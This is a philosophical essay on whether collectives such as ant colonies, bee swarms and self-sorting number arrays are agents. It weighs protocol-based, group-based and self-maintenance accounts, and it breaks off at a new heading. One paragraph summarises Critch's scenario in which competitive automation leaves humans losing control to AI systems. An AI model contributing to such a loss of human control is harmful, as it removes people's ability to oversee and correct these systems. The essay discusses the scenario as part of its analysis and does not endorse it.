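The same three judges can reach opposite verdicts under different voting rules, and a honeybee swarm's choice of nest also depends on the rules its scouts follow. On the group view, the court or swarm is the agent, and it uses these rules to decide. On the protocol view, the agent is the set of rules as the members carry them out, and the judges or bees are its substrate.

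No single work appears to defend this thesis for biological collectives, so one has to assemble the argument for it from related work:

1. A system is an agent to the extent that it is competent at reaching a goal.
2. A collective's competency survives the replacement of its members, as long as the new members follow the same rules.
3. The competency changes or disappears when the rules change, even if the members stay the same.
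4. Whatever persists when a competency persists, and changes when it changes, is the best candidate for the bearer of the goal.
5. So the rules, as members carry them out, are a better candidate for the agent than the members are.

Premise 1 comes from Fields and Levin, and anyone who requires more of an agent, such as self-maintenance, will reject it. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about what happens when someone replaces the members or changes the rules, which experiments on animals can test. The conclusion must include the words "as members carry them out" because the two-headed flatworms suggest that abstract rules alone do not determine the goal.

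Premise 4 is the weakest, because finding what makes a difference to a result does not by itself show what produces it. Suppose an orchestra replaces all its players. The symphony would sound much the same, but with a different score the same players would produce different music. By premise 4, the score would be the best candidate for the performer. Yet the musicians do the playing, and the score only explains why they play these notes and not others.

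A defender of this view can reply that it concerns rules in operation, whereas a printed score does nothing between concerts. But a score in operation is an orchestra playing, and anyone who holds the group view would call that the group.

The argument also compares the rules only with the members, not with the group. Premise 2 does not count against the group, which can also survive the gradual replacement of its members. Premise 3 better distinguishes the rules from the group, because the same court can adopt a new voting rule and reach a different verdict. But a person can also change how she makes decisions without becoming a different agent.

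### Levin on memories as agents

The nearest published position is Levin's account of memory in *Self-Improvising Memory* (2024). He asks how a memory can remain useful when the body and brain change drastically. A caterpillar might learn that a coloured disk means leaves are near. The butterfly it becomes has a largely rebuilt brain and drinks nectar, so instructions for crawling to a leaf are useless to it. Levin argues that something more general lasts, such as a link between the colour and food, and that the new brain has to reinterpret it. The experiment he cites, by Blackiston, Casey and Weiss (2008), showed the simpler result that adult moths avoided a smell they had learned to associate with electric shocks as caterpillars.

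Levin then questions the line between thoughts and thinkers. Memories might help shape the mind that will later use them, and so exert some minimal agency. He admits that calling a temporary pattern in a medium an agent seems crazy, but he thinks people are temporary patterns too.

In a note to *Self-Improvising Memory*, Levin suggests that organisms and other stable objects may be only the medium, and that "it is the persistent, deep pattern that is the true agent". In another, he imagines very dense beings from the centre of the Earth who would see people as brief ripples in a gas. He concludes that whether an observer sees the pattern or the medium as the agent depends on the observer's cognitive properties.

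If so, the choice between protocol and members has no answer that holds for every observer. That is a weaker claim than the protocol thesis, which says the rules are the better candidate. Levin also says he is giving the strongest versions of his claims, and that a more moderate version may prove more useful. In later work, including *Ingressing Minds* (2025), he has developed the stronger idea, proposing that living forms and behaviours come partly from a space of abstract patterns, comparable to the truths of mathematics, and that bodies act as interfaces to it.

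Levin's patterns are not quite protocols, because a memory is a state of a system, whereas a protocol is a rule for how members respond to states. He deliberately blurs this difference by asking whether any sharp line separates data from algorithms, but in ants the pattern and the rule are distinct. A pheromone trail is a pattern that contributes to its own persistence, while the trail rule produces many trails and outlasts each of them. Neither fact shows that the trail or the rule has a goal, because neither requires any correction of errors.

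One of Levin's examples supports the group view instead. A rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Cells in its paws touch the lever and cells in its gut receive the food, but no single cell has both experiences, so he attributes the memory to the rat as a whole.

### Genes, memes and songs

In another note, Levin contrasts his view with that of Richard Dawkins, who introduced *memes* in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Memes are units of culture, such as tunes and fashions, that spread by imitation. Levin thinks that treating such patterns as passive parts of a purely mechanical process misses opportunities that come from treating them as agents.

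Dawkins modelled memes on genes. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), he distinguishes *replicators*, which pass on copies of their structure, from *vehicles*, the larger units that carry replicators and help spread them. Genes are replicators, and organisms are usually vehicles. An ant dies within months or years, but copies of a gene that affects how she follows a trail can persist for millions of years. This *gene's-eye view* resembles the protocol thesis because it treats the copied information as more basic than the bodies that carry it.

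In *The Strategic Gene* (2012), the evolutionary biologist David Haig describes the gene in a way that makes it more like a protocol. He groups together the copies of a gene that cause an effect and the copies that spread because of it. In an ant colony, the copies that cause the effect can be in workers that collect food, and the copies that spread can be in the eggs that the food helps the queen produce. The strategic gene is therefore spread across several bodies, like the trail rule.

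This view gives the protocol thesis only limited support, because a gene is usually only one contribution to a protocol. Many genes affect how an ant detects scent, turns and lays pheromone, and sexual reproduction separates and recombines them each generation.

Second, spreading is a different goal from the one the group reaches. For example, a male mouse with one copy of the *t* haplotype, a chromosome variant, can pass it to more than 90% of his offspring instead of the usual half, although males with two copies are typically sterile or die before birth. The variant spreads well but does nothing to help a mouse find food or shelter. If the test of agency is competency at the group's task, success at being inherited cannot replace it. Dawkins used "selfish" to describe a gene's effect on its own frequency, not to claim that genes literally pursue aims.

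W. Ford Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen (2018) come closer to the idea of a process that recruits its performers. They observe that the collective functions of microbial communities are often more stable than the species that carry them out, an idea they summarize as "it's the song, not the singer". For example, different microbes can perform the steps of the nitrogen cycle, so the cycle can continue while the species change. They conclude that natural selection can act on such processes through their differential persistence. This makes a process a *unit of selection*, which need not act toward a goal.

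### Processes that continue whoever performs each step

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to play out regardless of which agents perform which steps. Its simplest example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up. The people at the front choose the route and those at the back follow, but who is at the front can change during the walk. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

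Critch suggests that such a process is robust because some control loop keeps it going. His main concern is AI, and he tells several versions of a story in which competition leads companies to automate until humans lose control. In one version they automate management first and in another engineering, but the competitive pressure produces the same result. He thinks the outcome can be explained through either the agents or the process, and that the two explanations are complementary, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. The first points to changing what the agents prefer, and the second to changing the pressures on them.

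Critch declines to call the processes agents because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to use the term, he offers an informal definition. A process that runs on other agents is itself an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of those agents.

An ant trail meets both conditions fairly well. The foraging process includes how each ant responds to pheromone but not, say, how she grooms herself, and removing one ant rarely stops it. The restaurant walk is a less helpful example for the protocol thesis. Each walker already intends to reach the restaurant, so the process has no goal beyond the one its members share.

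### Numbers that sort themselves

A surprising result in an animal might always be due to an unknown mechanism. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) avoided this problem in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* by studying computer programs whose rules they knew completely. They used lines of 100 numbers as a simple model of a body whose organs have to end up in the right order from head to tail.

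A conventional sorting program has one controller that sees the numbers and moves them. Zhang and colleagues instead let each number act for itself. They called each number a cell, gave it a fixed value, and had it follow one of three rules based on well-known sorting methods:

- **Bubble:** A cell compares itself with its two neighbours. It swaps with the left one if its own value is smaller, or with the right one if its own value is larger.
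- **Insertion:** A cell can see every cell to its left. If those cells are in order and its value is smaller than its left neighbour's, it swaps with that neighbour.
- **Selection:** A cell aims for a particular position, at first the far left. If its value is smaller than that of the cell there, the two swap. Otherwise it aims one place further right.

All three rules put the numbers in order. Zhang and colleagues then broke some of the cells. One kind of broken cell could not start a swap but could still take part when another cell started one. The other kind could not move at all. They counted how many cells in the final line had a smaller value than the cell before them, averaging over 100 runs:

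| Rule | Kind of broken cell | Errors with 1 broken cell | With 2 | With 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Others can move it | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection | Others can move it | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble | Fixed in place | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection | Fixed in place | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The self-sorting versions made fewer errors than the conventional ones. This is robustness in the ordinary sense, although the rules contain no instructions for handling broken cells.

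The rules also explain much of the pattern in these errors. Bubble cells swap only with their neighbours, so they cannot get past a broken cell that is fixed in place. The cells on each side of it sort separately, which usually leaves one error on each side, or about two per broken cell. Selection cells can swap past it, so usually only the broken cell is out of place, which makes one error.

### Whether the array takes detours

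Zhang and colleagues also looked for delayed gratification, the kind of detour in Watson's test of goal-directedness. They measured how well ordered the line was after each step and compared each loss of order with the gain that followed. In Bubble arrays, the ratio of gain to loss increased from 0.24 with no broken cells to 0.37 with three. In Insertion arrays it increased from 1.10 to 1.19, and in Selection arrays there was no clear trend. They conclude that Bubble and Insertion arrays backtrack in response to obstacles and not just at random.

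This would be important evidence of competency, but the result depends on how one measures distance from the goal. Suppose four cells stand in the order 2, 4, 1, 3. Only one cell, the 1, is smaller than the cell before it. If the 4 and the 1 swap, the order becomes 2, 1, 4, 3, and two cells are smaller than the ones before them. By this measure, the array has moved away from its goal.

We can also count every pair of cells in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. At first there are three such pairs: 2 and 1, 4 and 1, and 4 and 3. After the swap there are two, so the array is closer to its goal. Every swap under the Bubble and Insertion rules lowers the count by exactly one, because it exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. By this measure, these arrays never backtrack, with or without broken cells.

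The number of swaps fits this description. A random line of 100 different numbers has, on average, 100 × 99/4 = 2,475 pairs in the wrong order. Bubble arrays needed an average of 2,449 swaps and Insertion arrays 2,483. Both behave like Watson's ball rolling steadily downhill. A Bubble array with a broken cell that cannot move gets stuck before it is fully sorted. The apparent backtracking also increased with the number of broken cells in the conventional versions of both programs, so it does not depend on the cells acting for themselves.

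The arrays still have a goal in the minimal sense that if someone scrambled a sorted Bubble array, the same rule would sort it again. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as having no feedback, since no step checks whether an action has worked. But a Bubble cell repeatedly compares itself with its neighbours and moves when the order is wrong. This is a small error-correcting loop, although no cell measures the order of the whole line.

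### Clustering by rule

Zhang and colleagues next put cells that followed different rules in the same line. They call the rule that a cell follows its *algotype*. No cell could detect its own algotype or another cell's. Every mixture still sorted the line completely. The mixture of Bubble and Insertion took about as many swaps as either rule alone, and each of the other mixtures took a number between those of its two rules.

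During sorting, cells with the same rule tended to gather. Zhang and colleagues measured the proportion of neighbours that shared a rule, which started at about 0.5 and rose as the cells sorted. It returned to 0.5 at the end because they had assigned the rules at random and each cell's value determined its final place. As a control, they gave all the cells the same rule but gave each cell one of two labels.

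| Mixture | Highest clustering with two rules | Highest clustering with one rule under two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and Selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and Insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and Insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The controls also rose above 0.5 because taking the highest value in a long run picks out chance fluctuations. The effect of mixing rules is therefore the difference between the columns, which ranges from 0.04 to 0.12. Zhang and colleagues found it statistically significant, but the controls differ from one another by as much as 0.08, more than the effect in two of the three mixtures. Their figure caption also gives a lower peak of 60% for the mixtures.

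A difference in speed could explain much of the clustering. Selection arrays need only about 1,096 swaps, fewer than half as many as the others, so Selection cells may reach their part of the line first and end up side by side until the slower cells arrive and separate them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used only the values 1 to 10, with ten cells for each value, so that cells with equal values could stay clustered in a fully sorted line. Clustering lasted to the end in both mixtures that included Selection, at 0.65 with Bubble and 0.70 with Insertion. In the mixture of Bubble and Insertion, which work at similar speeds, clustering peaked early. Zhang and colleagues accept that this fits the speed explanation, though they also describe the cells as acting as if they had a strong affinity for their own kind.

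So far, the clustering looks like a side effect rather than a competency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may aim for a specific value, such as 0.69, but a process can settle at a value without correcting departures from it. A better test would be to scatter the clusters partway through a run and see whether they form again, and whether they do so by another route if the usual one is blocked. The sorting itself is more plausibly a competency, because it reaches the same order from any starting arrangement and partly succeeds when cells are broken.

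### What the mixed arrays do to the argument

The sorting arrays satisfy premises 2 and 3 almost by design. The same rule sorts a different set of 100 numbers, and reversing the rule sorts the original numbers from largest to smallest. This shows that the premises are coherent, but it is not evidence that ants or cells work the same way, because programmers chose the rules.

The mixtures create a problem for the protocol thesis. On that thesis, the numbers are substrate because the goal stays the same when new numbers replace the old ones. But the goal also stays the same when Selection replaces Bubble, or when half the cells follow one rule and half follow the other. By the same reasoning, the rule is substrate too, and whatever has the goal must be more abstract than the rule.

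A defender can answer that the real protocol is the part all three rules share, which moves smaller numbers to the left. Zhang and colleagues' last experiment gives this reply some support, because changing the shared part changed the goal. When one rule sorted upward and the other downward, the line never became fully sorted. It started at about 50% in upward order and reached about 74% when Bubble sorted upward and Insertion downward. It ended at about 38% when Selection sorted downward and Insertion upward.

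However, the defender has picked out the shared part by looking at which changes affect the result. If "the same protocol" means "whatever rules produce the same result", premise 3 is true by definition and no experiment could count against it. To avoid this, a defender has to say in advance which features of a rule make it the same protocol, then test whether the competency depends on them.

### The objection that abstract rules cause nothing

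An abstract rule such as "swap if your left neighbour is larger" cannot move anything, so the abstract protocol cannot be an agent unless one accepts something like Levin's space of active patterns. A defender can still point out that abstract facts explain what a machine does, even though the machine does the swapping. For example, a line of 100 numbers can have at most 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs in the wrong order, and every Bubble swap removes one. Any machine that follows the rule will therefore stop within 4,950 swaps, whatever its parts are made of.

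A running protocol is a physical process, so this objection does not apply to it, but a related one does. If the movements of individual ants already account for the trail, the running protocol seems to have nothing left to cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this *exclusion problem* for mental causes, which seem redundant if events in the brain already account for behaviour. But the same reasoning would also imply that the ants' molecules cause the trail and the ants do not. On a common account, a cause is something one could change in order to change its effect, and on that account the way members respond to one another is a cause of what the collective does.

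Copied rules have effects through their individual copies. Each ant's DNA affects how that ant follows a trail. Common descent explains why two ants behave alike, but it does not add another cause that acts on both of them now.

### The objection that a fixed rule does not adapt

An agent adjusts its behavior to its circumstances, whereas a rule stays the same. An abstract rule cannot change, by definition, because a modified rule is a different rule.

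The objection is much less persuasive against a running protocol, since a fixed rule can produce different behaviour in different conditions. If food runs out at one source, the same trail rule can bring ants to another. Selection cells have a simple memory, because each refused swap changes the position they aim for. Fixed rules can also include instructions for learning, as in Watson's example of members whose ties become stronger with experience. Many animals presumably learn through rules that do not change much.

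Even so, this kind of adaptation takes place in the state of the process, such as the scent on the ground or the strength of the ties, so it cannot be attributed to the rule alone. Bubble cells store only their positions, so a Bubble array corrects errors but never learns. In Hartl and colleagues' terms, it navigates a space without remapping it.

Copied rules change over generations through mutation and selection. If most colonies with an improved trail rule survive and most others die, the typical rule in the population becomes better suited to its surroundings without any copy having to learn. One could call the whole line of descent an adaptive system, but then the agent is an evolving population of rules. It responds over generations, while a colony has to respond to a lost food source within hours.

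### The objection that a protocol has no boundary

Abstract rules lack the boundaries that an agent must have. Two colonies on different continents can follow the same trail rule, but it would be odd to say that one agent is foraging in both places.

Running protocols are easier to locate. Each colony runs its own, and two colonies' protocols are separate because the ants in one do not respond to the scent or contact of ants in the other. But this boundary comes from the interactions among a particular set of ants, and one would identify the group by those same interactions. Critch's definition offers a way to distinguish the protocol from the group, since the boundary of a process can cut across its members, including an ant's response to pheromone but not her digestion. The boundary can also include the pheromone on the ground, which is an advantage of the protocol view in cases of stigmergy.

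A remaining difficulty is how to count protocols in the mixed arrays. A line of Bubble and Selection cells could be one protocol with two roles or two protocols sharing one line. One protocol seems the better description when both rules sort upward, because the line reaches a single result, while two seems better when they sort in opposite directions. The cells are interleaved and affect one another in both cases, so neither their positions nor their interactions determine how many protocols there are. The observer instead counts protocols by counting goals, which is circular because the protocol was meant to explain which goal the system has.

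Descent gives copied rules a different kind of clear boundary. A copy belongs to the line if it comes from an earlier copy, however far apart the ants that carry the copies are. But most of those ants never affect one another, so if an experimenter blocks a trail in one colony, the copies in other colonies do not respond. The line of descent does not correct errors as a unit, so it has no goal in the minimal sense.

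### The objection that the protocol explains without acting

Someone can accept premises 2 and 3 and still say that the members act while the protocol explains the pattern of their actions. Grammar, for example, helps explain why English speakers put words in a certain order, but the speakers are still the ones speaking. *a phylogeny of agents* describes how an economist might see an ant colony as a market, in which pheromone concentrations work like prices and ants respond to them. Such an economist relies heavily on the rules of exchange but treats the ants as the agents. A protocol can therefore be important to an explanation without being the agent.

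This objection succeeds against the abstract rule for the same reason as the objection about causes. Copied rules are a harder case, because evolutionary biologists often predict which genes will spread by asking what a gene would do if it were trying to leave more copies. Haig regards successful genes as stores of information about what has worked in past environments, so describing them in strategic terms is more than a figure of speech. But these genes still spread because of their effects, and the bodies that carry them produce those effects.

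The view is most defensible if "the protocol" means the running process. When an ant trail shifts to a new food source, one can say that the process changes course, or equally that the colony changes course by following its protocol. If the process includes the ants, their responses and their marks, the two descriptions may refer to the same events, and the protocol thesis becomes a version of the group view with more emphasis on organisation.

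Showing that the two views differ would require a case in which the group and the running protocol separate. If a group kept its goal while switching to quite different rules, that would support the view that the group is the agent. The protocol view would be supported if a running process moved into a new set of members and kept both its goal and its progress toward it.

Levin mentions unpublished preliminary data on an experiment of roughly this kind, in which tissue implants would carry the pattern memory of two-headed flatworms into ordinary ones. Implants contain donor cells, and those cells could cause a two-headed result themselves. The experiment would be more informative if the host worm still regrew two heads after all the donor cells were gone.

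## The view that only self-maintaining individuals are agents

In the argument for the protocol view, competency at reaching a goal is enough for agency, and List and Pettit's conditions are only a little stricter. Some philosophers of biology think both standards are too low, because a thermostat or a torpedo can reach a goal that belongs to its maker. They hold that an agent must have its own goals, which it gets by producing and maintaining itself.

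### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde begin with the ordinary idea of an agent as something that acts by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm. They draw three conditions from this idea that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for agency.

*Individuality* means that a system makes its own distinction between itself and its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every boundary depended on an observer, the observer's own boundary would depend on another observer, and so on. An organism stops this regress because its activity keeps it distinct from its environment whether or not anyone observes it. This requirement is stricter than having a Markov blanket.

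*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring this by energy, but a gliding bird relies mostly on the wind's energy and still acts. Statistical measures of influence also fail in some cases, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it follow nearly the same path. They settled on the ability to change the conditions of the interaction. If *S* is the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment and *Q* the set of conditions under which they interact, then

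d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*).

These equations treat the two sides alike. The agent breaks the symmetry when, for a limited time, its own state changes one of the conditions, *p*:

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*.

A diver uses her leg muscles to push off a rock into free fall, and gravity produces nearly all of the motion after that. Someone who slips off the rock falls in the same way, but did not bring about the change from standing to falling.

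*Normativity* means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravitation, so it has no norms. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they serve no norm, so Barandiaran and colleagues do not count them as actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets a norm of the kitten's body, but it is the mother who acts. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions.

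### How self-production is meant to ground norms

A thermostat set to 20 degrees can fail to hold that temperature, but the person who set it chose the standard, and failing does not harm the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues trace an organism's norms to its *precariousness*. A cell's components break down and its reactions use up their fuel, so the cell must keep replacing both to survive. Some conditions therefore help the cell continue and others destroy it, regardless of what anyone thinks. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom they quote, wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

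Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio gave a more exact account of this kind of organisation in a 2015 book on biological autonomy. They call a structure a *constraint* if it channels a process and stays much the same while the process runs. A set of constraints has *closure* when each one depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* (Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto, 2021) illustrates the idea with a bee. Her gut absorbs nutrients that keep her wings working, and her wings carry her to more food.

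Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) use closure to define biological functions. What guts do can explain why bees have them, because the gut helps maintain the bee that maintains the gut. The same loop sets a standard for whether a gut is working properly, and no observer has to choose that standard. Moreno and Mossio also require *regulation* for full autonomy, meaning that the system changes its own activity when a disturbance threatens it.

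It is debatable whether self-maintenance is enough to create norms. A candle flame melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning, yet few people would say that a flame ought to melt wax. Defenders of the autonomy account reply that the flame is a single constraint, not a set of constraints that sustain one another. That difference is real, but it is unclear why adding a second self-sustaining structure would create an "ought". On a more modest reading, a "norm" is just a standard for whether an activity helps the system continue, which is enough to distinguish a bacterium's goal from a thermostat's.

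Behaviour that works against survival is a further problem for the autonomy account. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues include the capacity for idiosyncratic and even self-destructive activity among the signs of agency. The account can describe some of this behaviour as error, as when a cell swims toward an attractant that turns out to be poisonous. It has more difficulty with a honeybee worker that stings a mammal and dies as a result. Her sting did what it evolved to do, so it was not an error, but the norm it met cannot come from her own self-maintenance.

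The norm could come from what keeps the colony going. Newman and colleagues similarly describe programmed cell death as a transfer of agency from the single cell to the group. Grounding norms in self-maintenance can therefore support attributing agency to the group rather than the member, although people usually cite the principle against group agency.

### Goal-directedness without agency

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea treat goal-directedness and agency as separate properties. They call a system goal-directed if it returns to its course after a disturbance and finds that course from different starting points. They attribute both abilities to a *field*, a larger physical structure that surrounds and guides the system.

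Their main example is a dung beetle that leaves a dung pile with its ball before other beetles can steal it. The beetle holds a straight course over stones and through grass. It needs its eyes, nerves and muscles to do this, but none contains information about which way leads away from the pile. The beetle gets its direction from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way out.

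Even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed on this theory, because gravity directs it to the bottom. This notion of goal-directedness is broader than the cybernetic one, under which a marble in a bowl has no goal.

Agency requires the guiding field to be inside the system. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers who move away from a beach. A rip current carries one of them out against her will, so she is goal-directed but not acting as an agent. The other leaves to escape noisy children. Her wish for quiet directs her muscles, and both are inside her. Agency comes in degrees, and a system generally has more of it when more of its internal levels direct the levels below them. A rock has almost none, a bacterium has some because it controls its flagella, and a beetle has much more.

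Babcock and McShea's theory and the autonomy account agree that a bacterium can be an agent, but they disagree about when it is most fully one. Moreno and Mossio connect a bacterium's agency with behaviour that contributes to its survival, such as climbing a food gradient. According to Babcock and McShea, the gradient partly controls the bacterium, which therefore has more agency when it tumbles aimlessly without one, even though it will eventually starve. They accept this consequence and argue that organisms thrive by giving up some of their agency to the environment.

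Babcock and McShea's theory also allows agents that are not alive. A hurricane's rotation shapes its eye and the wall of cloud around it, so they credit the hurricane with some control over its own parts. They say *A* controls *B* if changes in *A* reliably show up in *B*, a definition they take from the psychologist B. F. Skinner by way of Dennett. This seems too weak on its own, because the rotation of a wheel reliably changes the position of each spoke. They could call the wheel's agency negligible, but they would then be relying mostly on their requirement for many levels of control rather than on this definition.

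The distinction is useful even without the rest of the theory. Evidence that a collective reaches a goal, such as a shoal following shade or a colony adjusting its foraging to its hunger, does not show whether the control comes from inside the collective.

### Three criteria applied to five systems

Barandiaran and colleagues themselves judge whether the bacterium is an agent, as do Babcock and McShea, who also discuss insect colonies. The other verdicts below come from applying each criterion to the experiments on flatworms, ants and fish.

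| System | Individuality, asymmetry and norms | Closure and regulation | Internal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes: it rebuilds itself and swims toward what it needs | Yes: its parts maintain one another, and it adjusts its swimming | Some: it controls its flagella |
| Flatworm | Yes: it replaces its cells and acts to stay alive | Yes: its organs sustain one another, and it repairs damage | More: signals across the tissue direct cells, and nerves direct muscles |
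| Ant colony | Probably: queen, brood and workers sustain one another, and hunger changes foraging | Disputed: some tasks sustain one another, but regulation is uncertain | Some, if the colony is integrated enough to have an inside |
| Fish shoal | No: the fish go on living if the shoal breaks up | No: it has no structures that maintain one another | Little: light guides the shoal from outside |
| Trail protocol, running | Doubtful: marking and following sustain each other, but they do not act to preserve the trail | No: a single trail is one constraint | Some if the scent counts as inside, little if it does not |

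An abstract trail rule fails all three criteria, because it has no state to maintain or control.

An ant trail in use comes closer to being a self-maintaining individual than one might expect. Barandiaran and colleagues define an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on one another, so that any one of them would run down without the others. Marking the trail and following it depend on each other in this way.

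The definition also requires a system to change its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain the system, and an ant trail does not do this. When food runs out, returning ants stop marking the trail and it fades. The fading is bad for the trail, but it counts as a success by the colony's standard because it frees foragers to go elsewhere.

The protocol view could still be defended, because Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict autonomy to metabolism. They list sensorimotor loops and social habits among the processes that could make up an autonomous system, and they allow several such systems to overlap in the same material. A set of rules being carried out by animals could therefore be an agent if the rules sustained one another and acted to keep themselves going, even if the animals were agents too. A defender would have to find such a set in a real collective and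 show that its norms differ from the colony's.

### Whether colonies maintain themselves

Supporters of the group view can reply that an insect colony does for itself much of what a body does. Unlike a shoal, it feeds its members, raises new ones to replace those that die, and repairs its nest.

Japyassú and colleagues doubt that a colony can have a personality. They test the idea against three requirements that Moreno and Mossio set for cognitive systems. First, there must be closure between structures at the level of the colony. Second, the colony must process information on a different timescale from the interactions that drive it, as nerve signals run faster than the rest of the body's metabolism. Third, some structure must regulate the others when things go wrong.

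They examined seven cases of foraging, nest choice and division of labour in ants and honeybees. Four had closure and three had the difference in timescale, but none had regulation. A single ant trail, which they compare to a candle flame, lacks closure because it is only one constraint. Pharaoh's ants choosing between competing trails came closest, meeting two of the requirements.

Closure requires each structure to help sustain another, so nest-hunting honeybees are a questionable case. Japyassú and colleagues credit them with closure because scouts for rival sites send one another stop signals, but these signals tend to end the rival group's dancing. Foragers and the bees that process nectar inside the hive are a better example, since the processors need nectar and the foragers need the processors to unload them.

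The requirements are also stricter than a test of agency has to be, because Moreno and Mossio wrote them for cognition. A colony could fail them and still be a simple agent, like a bacterium.

Moreno himself takes a more favourable view of honeybees. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, argue that a honeybee colony controls the development of its own members. Young workers nurse the brood, then take on other jobs in the nest, and finally forage. Foragers produce a substance that delays nest workers' switch to foraging, which is ordinary negative feedback. But pheromones from the queen and the brood, which are not part of the workforce, also speed up or slow down the workers' development.

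This matters when a swarm settles in a new home. The colony cannot produce new workers for at least three weeks, so most of its workers become older than nurses usually are. Some of them, including former foragers, go back to nursing and regrow the glands that make food for larvae. Canciani and colleagues suggest that pheromones from the queen and brood may cause this reversal.

The colony can also replace its queen. Any fertilised honeybee egg can develop into a queen or a worker, depending on the size of the cell and the larva's food. If the queen dies, workers build the larger cells that queens need, and nurses feed the larvae in them on royal jelly. The colony restores a part its future depends on, which is closer to healing than anything a shoal does.

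Canciani and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to every social insect. In some species of *Pheidole* ants, soldiers give off a pheromone that stops larvae from becoming soldiers. If there are too many soldiers, fewer larvae become soldiers, and the ratio of soldiers to other workers returns to its best level within a few generations of workers. Canciani and colleagues regard this as local feedback without higher control, because the number of soldiers drives the process. Yet the feedback corrects a disturbance to a property of the whole colony, so it is a better example of a colony-level goal than many examples that involve a hierarchy.

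The line between feedback and higher control is not sharp in honeybees either. Brood cannot survive without nurses, so the amount of brood pheromone depends partly on the workers it affects. And a queen's pheromone is still one member's influence on the others. Canciani and colleagues answer that control is spread across the queen, the brood and several groups of workers. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the control to the colony without assuming a further controller above the bees.

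The two assessments of honeybees are compatible because they concern different activities. Canciani and colleagues describe how a colony maintains its workforce over weeks, while Japyassú and colleagues mostly examine choices that take hours or days. A colony may regulate its composition well and still choose a nest by a simpler process.

### Whether the criteria only describe familiar organisms

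Another reply is that philosophers modelled their idea of an agent on cells and animals, so cells and animals were bound to qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues do rely on common usage, and they call their definition a proposal that they may have to revise in light of evidence. The usual marks of an organism are also unreliable. *Autonomy as a property that characterizes organisms* points out that some organisms lack physiological unity and that close cooperation does not always require genetic relatedness.

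Social amoebae do not easily fit any list based on familiar animals. They live as separate cells, then gather into a single moving body when food runs short. Newman and colleagues leave open whether such a temporary collective is a new kind of individual or something in between.

The criteria are less tied to organisms than this objection suggests, since neither the three conditions nor closure rules out a collective merely because it has members. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions do not mention being alive, and she applies them to groups that contain human beings. Mossio and Bich (2017) concede in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that symbioses or ecosystems might have closure and so have goals of their own.

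The remaining disagreement is about the purpose of the word "agent". A robot might find its way home by many routes and past many obstacles, yet fail Barandiaran and colleagues' stricter test because its designers set its task. Someone who wants to predict and redirect the robot's behaviour will care most about its competency, while someone who wants to know whose goal it is pursuing will care more about self-maintenance. Barandiaran and colleagues explain well what makes a goal a system's own, but they do not show that competency is unimportant in systems that lack goals of their own.

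### Norms of one's own and moral standing

Peter Singer argues in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests at all. On this view, even if poison is bad for a bacterium by the bacterium's own standard, that would not be enough to give the bacterium an interest in avoiding it. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer adds that a plant seeks light for its own good only in a metaphorical sense, and that one might as well speak of the good of a guided missile.

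Paul Taylor argued the opposite in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He held that every organism is a centre of goal-directed activity with a good of its own, and so has moral standing whether or not it is aware of anything.

The autonomy account partly answers Singer's comparison of plants to missiles. A plant's growth toward light helps keep the plant alive, which gives the plant a good of its own. A missile has no such good, because its target is set by the people who built and launched it, and hitting that target destroys it.

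It does not follow that anyone has a duty to promote the plant's good. "Light helps this plant to continue" is a description, and deriving a duty from it requires a further moral premise, which Taylor accepted and Singer rejects. Anyone who accepts that premise has to give some weight, though perhaps very little, to the bacteria that an antibiotic kills.

Collectives make it harder to apply the premise that every self-maintaining individual has a good that counts morally. When a worker bee dies defending her hive, her death is bad for her and useful to the colony. If the bee and the colony are both self-maintaining individuals, someone has to decide how to compare their goods. Her cells maintain themselves too, so the same life could be counted at three levels. Tying moral standing to experience avoids this problem, unless experience also exists at more than one level.

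### Whether a group could have experiences

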